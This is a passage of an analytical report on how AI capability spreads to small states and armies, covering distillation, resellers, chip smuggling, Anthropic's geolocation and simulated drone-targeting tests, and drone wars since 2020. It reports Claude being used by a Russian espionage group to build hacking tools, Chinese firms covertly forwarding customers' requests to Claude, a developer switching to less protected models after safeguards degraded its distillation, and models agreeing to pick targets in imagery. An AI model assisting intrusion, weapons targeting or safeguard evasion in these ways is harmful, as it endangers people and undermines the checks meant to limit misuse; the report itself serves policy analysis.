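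Distillation helps a developer follow the leader closely, but it is a poor way to overtake it. It cannot reproduce everything the stronger model can do, and a developer that relies on it needs continuing access to the leader's newest models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had used about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to improve one of Alibaba's, warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

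Most governments could manage a project of that size. They would still need a good model to improve, and a small state would almost certainly start from someone else's open-weight model.

### Buying access from a barred country

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, Russia or Iran. People there can still reach it through resellers, who run thousands of accounts under false identities and sell access to them. MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. The service offers only American models and none of MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concludes that its purpose was to collect customers' conversations as training material.

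Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, an American model, and passed off the answers as their own. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), supplied footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities, and asked whether a man was behaving abnormally. The requests forwarded from another customer, an IT worker handling data from an agency associated with the Russian defence ministry, included working login details for a government database.

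A customer that rents AI gets the capability, but the supplier may see what the customer does with it. A small state that plans its operations with a foreign model therefore has to trust the company that runs the model, and possibly other companies the state has never heard of.

### Theft

A Russian espionage group carried out the theft most directly relevant to autonomous weapons. Anthropic found that the group's activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones and their suppliers.

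The group copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components. It also stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system, the programs and instructions engineers use to build on that system. The group spent several days reverse-engineering the kit and recovered the system's design, a list of its parts, the names of suppliers and details of an unannounced product.

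The group used Claude throughout to build hacking tools, break into networks and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material. AI capability that had already leaked through access to a commercial model therefore helped cause the next leak. A few days of analysis is much faster than the six or seven years North Korea needed to copy the Scud, but North Korea's figure includes building factories. Russia would still have to make the hardware or buy the same parts from the same suppliers.

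### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still brought some in. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

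Renting chips abroad is often legal and seems to matter more than smuggling them in. Chinese companies had access to foreign cloud capacity equal to about a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, and were on course for 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*. If these figures are right, China was renting several times as much computing power in 2026 as smugglers brought in during 2024.

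A few weeks after those forecasts, on 15 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this route with a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. One company that American officials may have had in mind is Megaspeed, of Singapore, which is suspected of selling such access to Chinese companies (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*).

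Most small states are in a different position from China, because a government on good terms with Washington can buy chips and does not need many to run an open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.5 terabytes, slightly more than the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. Two ordinary AI servers with eight chips each could therefore run a copy. Almost any defence ministry could afford two such servers, and one under sanctions could get them from smugglers. Running thousands of copies at once would be far more expensive.

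### Armies that use open models

Armed forces have been adapting open models for years. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had used an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to build a tool for military intelligence and decision-making. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could not practically enforce them once someone had downloaded the model.

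The PLA no longer needs an American model for such work. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen PLA purchasing notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. Chinese military researchers still learn from American models, according to another Reuters investigation, which reviewed more than 80 papers and patents (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). In one paper, members of a PLA intelligence and cyberwarfare unit explained that they could not give secret material to an outside company's model, so they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize computer code. They then trained a Chinese model on those summaries and ran it inside military networks.

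Other researchers used distillation to shrink models to fit on weapons. A team at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology made an image-processing model small enough to run on a drone, to help the drone navigate and choose targets after losing contact with its operator. People who fear proliferation worry most about this kind of autonomy in cheap weapons, and it does not require a frontier model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier.

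Research papers and purchasing notices show what an army is interested in. They are weak evidence of what works, because researchers have reasons to exaggerate and many purchases never lead to anything soldiers use.

### What does not leak easily

Computing capacity is much more concentrated than models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. They identified the cooling units on each building from satellite images and used the amount of heat those units could remove to estimate how much power the computers could use. They then estimated which chips Huawei had available to fill the buildings.

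Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger data centre in China has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of the range is about 12%. They think at most two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

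China's best open model can be three months behind even though one of the country's largest data centres has a fourteenth of the leader's capacity, because a follower can reach a known level of ability with much less computing power than the leader first needed. But if AI takes over much of AI research, the lead in computing capacity may matter most.

The ability to make chips spreads even more slowly than the chips themselves. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. Smuggling memory could not easily close the gap. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.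 Chinese chips also run on less reliable software, and Epoch AI expects in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

Operational data leaks less than software because few armies have much of it, and those few guard it. Researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences tested a target-recognition model in simulated operations with drones, ships and uncrewed submarines. Simulations are useful, but a real enemy will camouflage, jam and deceive in ways the simulations' designers did not think of.

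Skilled people have traditionally been the scarcest input, as Libya found with its centrifuges. AI is beginning to change this in hacking. Anthropic describes campaigns against many victims by a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy, and judges that a year earlier each campaign would have needed many skilled operators. The targets in these campaigns were often poorly defended, and AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders, so this evidence applies better to attacks on neglected systems than to attacks on well-run military networks.

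| What the state needs | Where a small state stands |
|---|---|
| A capable model | Can download one that is months behind the frontier |
| Chips to run it | Can afford a few servers, but not the capacity for thousands of copies |
| Commercial access to the best models | Can usually buy it, but the supplier can withdraw it and may see the data |
| Stolen designs | Within reach of a small hacking unit, though of little use without engineers and factories |
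| Capacity to train a frontier model | Out of reach for nearly all, except a few very rich states with foreign chips |
| Advanced chipmaking | Out of reach, apart from rare exceptions such as Taiwan |
| Data from combat | Only if it has fought recently or has an ally that shares |
| Skilled staff | Few, though AI can now replace some of them in hacking |

A small state can get the top half of this list but little of the bottom half. This would make it more dangerous to its neighbours, though it would still depend on its suppliers.

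### What the controls have achieved

Chinese companies have stayed within a few months of the best public models despite American chip restrictions, which have probably made keeping up more expensive and held China's computing capacity well below what it would otherwise be. How long that shortfall lasts depends partly on US export policy. Selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

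By late November 2026, the United States and its AI companies were acting against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). According to a forecast made less than two weeks after the rule on remote access, the lag of Chinese models could grow to as much as nine months (Ahmed, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). Tighter controls also give China a stronger reason to buy from Huawei.

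Washington has also used export controls on AI models themselves. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

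The withdrawal showed that a government can switch off a closed model for everyone who relies on it, but it did little to preserve a lead. Nineteen days without access could delay a company that was distilling those models by about nineteen days, and the company would keep the answers it had already collected. The withdrawal also gave any foreign ministry or army that had built a system on one of the models a good reason to choose an open one next time.

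If one model has safeguards against copying, a competitor can copy another. Z.ai first tried to distil the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic reports that Fable's protections made the results worse, and Z.ai's staff switched to an older Claude model and one from another American company. Such safeguards are therefore only as effective as those on the least protected model of similar ability.

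An open model's developers are best placed to limit it, before they release it. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before releasing the parameters, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

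The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so this removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Anyone with the servers to run the model can now use the rest, and a government with its own collection of attack code could try to train the missing part back in.

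## Tests of AI models on targeting and weapons software

A model's score on tests of general ability or hacking poorly predicts whether it can help an army find and hit a target. The most detailed public tests of those skills are in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Locating people from scraps of information and writing guidance software have long required scarce experts. Anthropic tested how far AI could replace them, and how close an open-weight model comes to the best closed ones.

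The company tested four of its own models. It restricts access to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and sells Opus 5 and the less capable Sonnet 5 to the public. The main open-weight model in the tests was Kimi K3, the predecessor of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Finding people

One test used 6,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Each model had to work out where the photographer had stood, without seeing the location data or searching the web. Another test used a week of posts from each of 1,697 anonymised Twitter users, and the models had to estimate where each user lived. The models could search the web in this test, but a monitor blocked attempts to look up the posts themselves.

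| Model | Median error, photographs | Photographs placed within 1 km | Median error, Twitter users' homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 21 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 22 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26 km |

All five models did well at estimating where Twitter users lived, compared with the median error of 727 km from guessing New York for everyone. Kimi K3 did nearly as well as the best model. But only 8% of users had a home that at least one model could reliably place within a kilometre, and most of them had mentioned a specific place, such as a student hall.

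How far Kimi K3 trailed in locating photographs depends on the measure. Its median error was ten times Mythos Preview's, but it placed almost as many pictures within a kilometre of their true location as Opus 5 did. Its large errors would matter little to a user who could check its answers another way.

Anthropic also invented two protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata, and had the models work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person. Kimi K3 was about as good as the best models on easy and medium cases but fell behind when people had hidden their identities better. An analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read a typical case of 37,000 words, while Mythos Preview read and analysed one in about 11 minutes. The posts were computer-generated and sometimes repetitive, so Anthropic uses the scores to compare models, not to predict how they would do on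 real accounts.

Secret police forces do this kind of work, and the open model's performance on it was fairly close to that of frontier models. Like commercial spyware, open models could help governments watch their critics, because the governments would need fewer analysts.

It is less clear whether the best models now beat people at working out where a photograph was taken. Anthropic took its human figures from 458 matches of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of Google Street View scenes. Players in the top 0.01% had a median error of 151 km, four times that of Mythos Preview. However, the players saw different scenes from the models and could move around in them.

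*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared players and models more fairly, using scenes from the same set. Three top players named the right country 90%, 97% and 97% of the time. The best model scored 91%, and small open-weight models scored between 58% and 69%. These models were older than the ones Anthropic tested. Georgia Tech (2026) reported that by July 2026 Radu Casapu, the game's world champion and one of the GeoRC researchers, thought only a handful of players might still outperform some of the top models.

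Independent results for other closed models are similar to Anthropic's. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,536 Flickr photographs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% of them within a kilometre of where they were taken, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17.2%. Both models rarely gave a photograph's exact coordinates, so they had probably not just memorised the answers. The better of two general-purpose open-weight models placed only 3% within a kilometre, but it dated from early 2025, so this result exaggerates the current gap between open and closed models.

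Jiang and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers usually test specialised geolocation systems. Many of these systems search a database of pictures, which often includes others by the photographer who took the test picture. With those removed, the share of test pictures that the leading system placed within a kilometre of the right location fell from 25% to 12%. Its original score therefore partly reflected its ability to recognise photographers, which the test was not supposed to measure.

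### Guiding simulated drones

In the weapons tests, each model received written instructions and wrote flight software for a small simulated drone. The model had 12 launches in most tests and 15 in one, and could revise its software after seeing the result of each launch. Conditions varied at random from launch to launch, but every model faced the same variations. No model had internet access or human help.

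The models had to fly the drone into a vehicle, drop a payload near a target, and reach a destination while an enemy interfered with GPS.

| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, easily visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Drop within 5 m of a fixed target | Nearly 100% | 92% | Nearly 100% | 83% | 92% |
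| Drop within 5 m of a slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under half |
| Drop within 5 m of a weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Typical distance from destination when GPS drops out | 15–20 m | Just under 30 m | Just under 30 m | Over 100 m | Over 100 m |

Across the vehicle task's nine settings, Opus 5 hit on 20% of 540 launches and Kimi K3 on 1.6%, or about nine hits. Nearly all of Kimi K3's hits came on the easiest setting. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. Kimi K3 flew well with an accurate GPS signal, but interference easily misled it. When the false signal drifted slowly instead of cutting out, every model did poorly, and none succeeded on the hardest route.

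The vehicle scores include launches that a model used to find its own mistakes, so they don't measure the hit rate of the finished software. A model that missed six times and then hit six times would score 50%, even if the final version of its software worked nearly every time. An army would use only the final version and could copy it onto thousands of drones.

Small differences in the table may be due to luck. Each model had 60 launches in each vehicle setting, but these came from only five attempts, and the launches within an attempt used successive versions of the same software. Five attempts are too few to show that Mythos Preview is better than Mythos 5 at hitting a parked car. The gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is much too large to attribute to luck.

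The nearest equivalent from outside Anthropic is Drone-Bench, by the AI testing company Andon Labs. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes the results. The test is only partly independent because Anthropic advised on the benchmark, though it had no access to it. Andon Labs asked 15 closed models to write software that would make a drone find and follow a specific person in an office, and compared the results with software its own staff wrote with AI help. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the staff's software on four of the five parts of the job in its best runs, but on only three on average. Models typically needed about six more months of progress to do reliably what they had first managed once.

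Andon Labs then put Fable 5's software on a real drone. It followed a person more closely than the staff's software did, but it could not get from one room to another because it mistook a wall for a doorway. The test took place in a quiet office, with a slow drone and nobody trying to interfere.

Models are worse at directing a drone's flight themselves than at writing software for it. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, Andon Labs reported that models were "really bad" at steering a drone one movement at a time. *MissionBench*, which tested 22 open and closed models on 120 simulated inspection, manipulation and patrol missions, found that the best model completed fewer than 35% of them.

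### An uneven gap

Opus 5 succeeded about 1.2 times as often as Kimi K3 at dropping a payload on a fixed target, five times as often at hitting a parked vehicle and nearly thirty times as often at hitting a moving one. An overall lag of a few months is an average that doesn't show these differences, which matter to an army with a particular task to do.

A government fighting rebels who cannot jam its drones might find Kimi K3 nearly as useful as a closed model for some purposes. Against an army that jams, hides and keeps moving, Kimi K3 would be a poor substitute, although Opus 5 would often fail too. The closed models' advantage was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. If a closed model solved the hardest tasks first, its owner could have an advantage in the conditions of a major war, at least until an open model caught up.

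Kimi K3's results are already out of date. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that the model had scored 32.2% in British and American government tests of hacking, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. By December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42 to run.

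Nobody seems to have published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Anthropic's drone tasks. The model has improved at hacking, and it has probably improved at the drone tasks too, since both involve writing and correcting software, but the size of that improvement is unknown. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tests whether Kimi K3.1 Pro and other recent models would agree to pick out targets in drone and satellite images. They usually agreed, but the paper does not measure how accurately they picked out the targets.

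Anthropic has an interest in how people read these results. It has a dispute with Moonshot over distillation, and it uses the tests to argue for more research on the safety of open-weight models and for protecting democracies' lead in chips. Later the same month, it published a report criticising the safeguards on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3 (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). It had also lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to remove limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026).

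These interests probably affected the choice of tests and the tone of the conclusions more than they affected the numbers. Anthropic warns that the gap "should not be mistaken for safety", but by its own figures Kimi K3 failed most of the harder drone tasks. The photograph results are the easiest to believe, because outsiders found much the same with other companies' models. No outsider has confirmed the gap in drone software.

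### Scores and uplift

A test score measures what a model can do by itself. This can be very different from uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. If a model completes half of a set of engineering tasks, an army whose engineers already complete 90% may gain only some speed. A group that could complete 5% may gain a great deal, provided its members can tell whether the software works.

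Anthropic did not measure uplift, which would require comparing how similar people do the same job with and without AI. Holder's *DroneBench*, a separate benchmark despite its name, mentions a small study of this kind from November 2025, in which Anthropic employees without robotics training completed tasks with robot dogs about twice as fast when they had AI. That result may not apply to soldiers using weapons, since the participants worked at an AI company and used robot dogs in a safe test area.

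Holder, who works on aircraft autonomy, found that Claude models' success rate on drone-control problems rose from about 20% to 60% in three months. But he doubts that uplift is the main danger, because he thinks a determined person could have written the necessary software in 2022. If he is right, the models are replacing expertise that was less scarce than Anthropic assumes, at least for simple drones.

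The scores could also understate what a model adds. Anthropic regards them as a minimum because a real user could search the web, test real hardware and correct the kinds of mistakes that held back the weaker models. A competent engineer might therefore get much more out of Kimi K3 than its 1.6% score would indicate. People do find weaker models useful. All but one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) involved models below the company's top tier, although restrictions on the strongest models may partly explain this.

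A state with working software still needs explosives, airframes, a production line and a test range. Simulated cameras and weather are simpler than real ones, and a program that works on a simulated drone may fail on a real one with slightly different parts. A group in Yemen used Claude instead of software engineers to work on a guided rocket, and the rocket's test launch appears to have failed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

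Uplift also depends on how else a state could get weapons. A government with money and a willing supplier can buy finished armed drones from Türkiye or China, so a model that helps it design its own may add little. A government under sanctions has more to gain from such help, but it will also have more trouble getting parts.

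## Drones and autonomous weapons in use since 2020

Governments and rebel groups have fought several wars with armed drones since 2020, and these wars provide better evidence than simulations do about what the weapons do for their owners. Human pilots controlled most of the drones. Far less is known about weapons that pick their own targets, and most of the evidence about them comes from people with a stake in what is reported.

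### Who sells armed drones

Drone Wars UK counts 54 countries that operate large armed drones, and most of them bought the drones abroad. The Center for a New American Security attributes about 65% of sales from 2018 onwards to Türkiye, 26% to China and 8% to the United States.

Türkiye's success began with Baykar's TB2, a drone that carries about 150 kg, stays in the air for about a day and costs roughly $5 million, far less than an American Reaper. Its payload is too small to fall under the strictest category of the missile export rules. By 2024 Baykar reported contracts with more than thirty countries.

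The early TB2 drone depended on a Canadian camera. Canada stopped supplying the camera in October 2020, after evidence emerged that Azerbaijan was using it in a war with Armenia. Baykar, the TB2's manufacturer, switched to a Turkish camera and kept selling drones. The embargo came too late to affect that war, and Baykar's switch left Canada without leverage over the drone's use in later ones.

China delivered about 282 armed drones to 17 countries in roughly the decade to 2022, according to SIPRI, while the United States delivered 12, all to Britain and France. Some buyers were disappointed. An American inspector general reported in 2019 that only one of Iraq's CH-4 drones was fit to fly, and Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale the same year. China matters more today as a source of parts, since both Russia and Ukraine have built small drones with Chinese motors, batteries and cameras.

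Iran has fewer customers, but it has helped several of them make their own drones. It opened a factory in Tajikistan in 2022 and gave parts and training to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls north-western Yemen. Its most important customer is Russia, which began firing Iranian Shahed-136 drones at Ukraine in September 2022. The Shahed flies to preset coordinates and explodes. It can travel well over 1,000 km and probably costs $20,000 to $50,000 to make.

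Leaked documents described a deal worth about $1.75 billion for Russia to make 6,000 Shahed drones in Tatarstan. The price, about $290,000 per drone, included the technology. The factory was working by 2023, and Russia had copied the Shahed much faster than North Korea had copied the Scud. In July 2025, Russia launched more than 6,000 long-range drones and decoys at Ukraine.

The United States has also copied Iran's Shahed drone. An Arizona company developed a similar drone, called LUCAS, which costs about $35,000 each, and American forces used it against Iran in 2026. The design of a cheap weapon thus spread from a heavily sanctioned country to a superpower, the reverse of the direction assumed in most discussions of leakage.

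### Azerbaijan and Ethiopia

In September 2020 Azerbaijan launched an offensive to retake Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region that had broken away from it in the early 1990s. Azerbaijan's TB2 drones found tanks and guns, then struck them or directed artillery onto them. Israeli-made Harops, which circle until they find a radar or other target and then dive into it, attacked air defences. Azerbaijan also sent old, uncrewed biplanes over the front so that Armenian batteries would fire and reveal their positions. After 44 days Armenia had lost more than 200 tanks and accepted a ceasefire that gave up much of the territory Armenian forces had held.

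Drones probably helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia much faster and with fewer losses. Within a few years, Azerbaijan had bought the kind of air control that usually requires a large fleet of fighters. It would have been the favourite even without drones, because oil revenue had let it outspend Armenia on its armed forces by about three to one. Its infantry also captured the decisive hill town, Shusha, by advancing on foot through forests and ravines, often in fog that limited what drones could see. In September 2023, Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in about a day, and nearly all of the region's Armenians fled.

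Drones helped Ethiopia's government turn back a rebel advance in 2021. In November of that year, rebels from the northern region of Tigray came within about 200 km of the capital, Addis Ababa. The government used drones from China, Türkiye and Iran against rebel columns and supply trucks strung out along the main road. By late December the rebels had retreated to Tigray. One of their commanders, Tsadkan Gebretensae, told the *New York Times* that as many as ten drones had been overhead at once.

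Drones were not the only cause of the retreat, since the Tigrayans were also far from their supplies and faced a mass call-up of government recruits and regional militias. But this is probably still the best example of drones helping to save a government. Three suppliers that disagree about much else armed the same side, which suggests that none of them alone could have forced Ethiopia to stop. The drones were less useful for ending the war, which lasted until November 2022. In January 2022 a strike on a camp for displaced people at Dedebit killed more than fifty. Ethiopia has since used drones against another rebellion, in the Amhara region, without defeating it.

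### Sudan

In Sudan, the army and a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), have been at war since April 2023, and both have drones. The army obtained Iranian Mohajer-6 drones within months and used them in early 2024 to help retake parts of Omdurman, across the Nile from the capital, Khartoum. It then bought TB2s from Baykar. The *Washington Post* reported a $120 million contract for six of them, with control stations and 600 warheads. The army recaptured Khartoum in March 2025.

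The RSF replied with Chinese-made drones that investigators think reached it through the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming it. In May 2025 the RSF spent several days attacking Port Sudan, the army's temporary capital on the Red Sea, with drones. The city is hundreds of kilometres from the nearest front line and had been one of the safest places in the country. In October the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last big stronghold in Darfur, after a siege of about eighteen months.

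Drones have therefore helped both sides win battles in Sudan, but they have not helped either side win the war. This fits Schwartz, Chin and Bartos's argument that drones prolong civil wars, although with well-supplied foreign backers on both sides, the war was likely to be long anyway. An advantage in bought drones can also be brief. The RSF went from being the target of long-range drones to using them in little more than a year.

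### Iran and the Houthis against stronger states

The Houthis began attacking merchant ships near the Red Sea in November 2023 with missiles, drones and explosive boats. They attacked more than 100 ships and sank four. Shipping companies rerouted vessels around Africa, and traffic through the Suez Canal fell by more than half.

The United States bombed the Houthis from 15 March to 6 May 2025, at a cost of more than $1 billion. In roughly six weeks, the Houthis shot down at least seven Reaper drones, worth about $30 million each. The campaign ended with a deal in which the Houthis stopped attacking American ships but not Israel, and in July they sank two more merchant ships. They govern one of the world's poorest countries, yet they kept most of their freedom to act after fighting a superpower. Drones helped them do this, as did missiles and Yemen's location, since ships have to pass close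 to its coast.

Iran's drones have done less well against a prepared defence. In April 2024 Iran launched about 170 drones at Israel, and none reached the country. In the war of June 2025 it launched about 1,000, and Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them. Israeli aircraft flew over Iran almost freely during that war.

In the war that began in February 2026, Iran had more targets, and closer ones, than before. It fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf Arab states. The United Arab Emirates reported more than 500 drones in the first two days and said it had shot down over 90% of them. One drone that got through the defences killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. Tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, almost stopped in the first weeks.

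Cheap drones helped Iran make the war costly for countries that could not stop every attack. They did not deter the United States and Israel from attacking or keep enemy aircraft out of Iranian airspace.

The stronger side also used AI, mainly to choose targets faster. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy cited the American campaign, which struck up to 1,000 targets a day, as an example of growing reliance on AI to generate targets (Gulf News, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, 2026). Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked whether the people supervising such systems exercise real judgement or merely approve the software's recommendations.

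The number of targets does not show whether officers checked each one adequately. If one officer spent ten minutes checking each target, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift each for 21 officers. The United States could easily find that many, but a small state that bought a similar system might not have 21 officers qualified to question its output.

### The case that drones have changed little

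*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) rejects the idea that drones favour attackers, make weak forces equal to strong ones or end close combat. The Gillis also argued that stolen plans are not enough to copy an advanced fighter jet.

Calcara and colleagues describe air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. An attacker tries to find targets while keeping its aircraft hidden from radar, and a defender tries to find the aircraft while hiding its own launchers. The TB2 drone is slow and has no room for strong defences, so a competent opponent should see it and shoot it down. It succeeds when the opponent's air defences are old or badly run, or when its own side supports it with jamming and good planning. They found this pattern in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where Armenia's air-defence batteries were mostly Soviet designs poorly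 suited to small, slow targets.

Ukraine's experience with the TB2 suggests that drones of this kind are vulnerable to organised air defences. The TB2 destroyed Russian vehicles and air-defence systems in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, when Russian units had advanced without proper cover. Once Russia organised its air defences, Ukraine could rarely use the drone near the front. The Houthis have also shot down US Reapers, and Israel and its allies intercepted most of the drones that Iran launched at Israel.

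The theory explains small drones less well. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, cost several hundred dollars each. In early 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated that tactical drones accounted for 60–70% of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment in Ukraine, although 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones missed their targets. If each drone costs $500 and 75% miss, an army spends about $2,000 on drones per hit, so it can tolerate losses that would end a TB2 programme.

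Long-range drones create a similar budget problem for the defender. Suppose an attacker launches 100 drones at $35,000 each, and the defender shoots down 90 with missiles that cost $1 million apiece. The attack costs $3.5 million and the defence $90 million, and ten drones still get through. If the defender instead uses $3,000 interceptor drones and needs two for each kill, shooting down the same 90 costs $540,000. Ukraine has moved towards using interceptor drones. Air defence still matters, as Calcara and colleagues say, but a rich state with a few excellent batteries may be less well protected than a poorer one with thousands of cheap interceptors.

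Skill has remained important. FPV pilots need practice and support from people who repair drones, change radio frequencies and spot targets, and both armies in Ukraine have built large organisations for this. Heavy drone use has also made it dangerous for either army to gather forces for an assault, and the front has moved slowly. Drones have not given attackers a general advantage in Ukraine, so Calcara and colleagues look right on this point.

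Surprise attacks are a worrying exception. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and attacked bombers parked at air bases, one of them in Siberia. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps ten. Some of these bombers can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack, but the raid demonstrated the kind of first-strike advantage that is dangerous in Fearon's model. A country that keeps costly aircraft in the open now has to worry about attack by a much weaker neighbour.

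### Drones that reportedly chose their own targets

Most drones in these wars flew to fixed coordinates or had a pilot. Many newer ones carry software that keeps them on a target after jamming cuts the radio link, but a person still picks the target. The evidence for weapons that pick their own targets comes mainly from three incidents.

The earliest reported case is from Libya in 2020. A UN panel reported that Turkish-made drones there "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. The panel's report describes the drones' capabilities more clearly than their use, and Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) notes that it leaves unclear whether they killed anyone.

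In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut in 2024, programmed to attack whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that the drones had no radio link and sent back no video. Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

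The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and forbids the use of AI in the last stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy's account is plausible, since software that could recognise a truck or a person was easy to get by 2024, but it comes from one person, who works in an industry that benefits from impressive stories. Nobody watched the attack, so the deaths of two soldiers were inferred from later pictures. Even if he is right about the bodies, other weapons in use nearby could have killed them.

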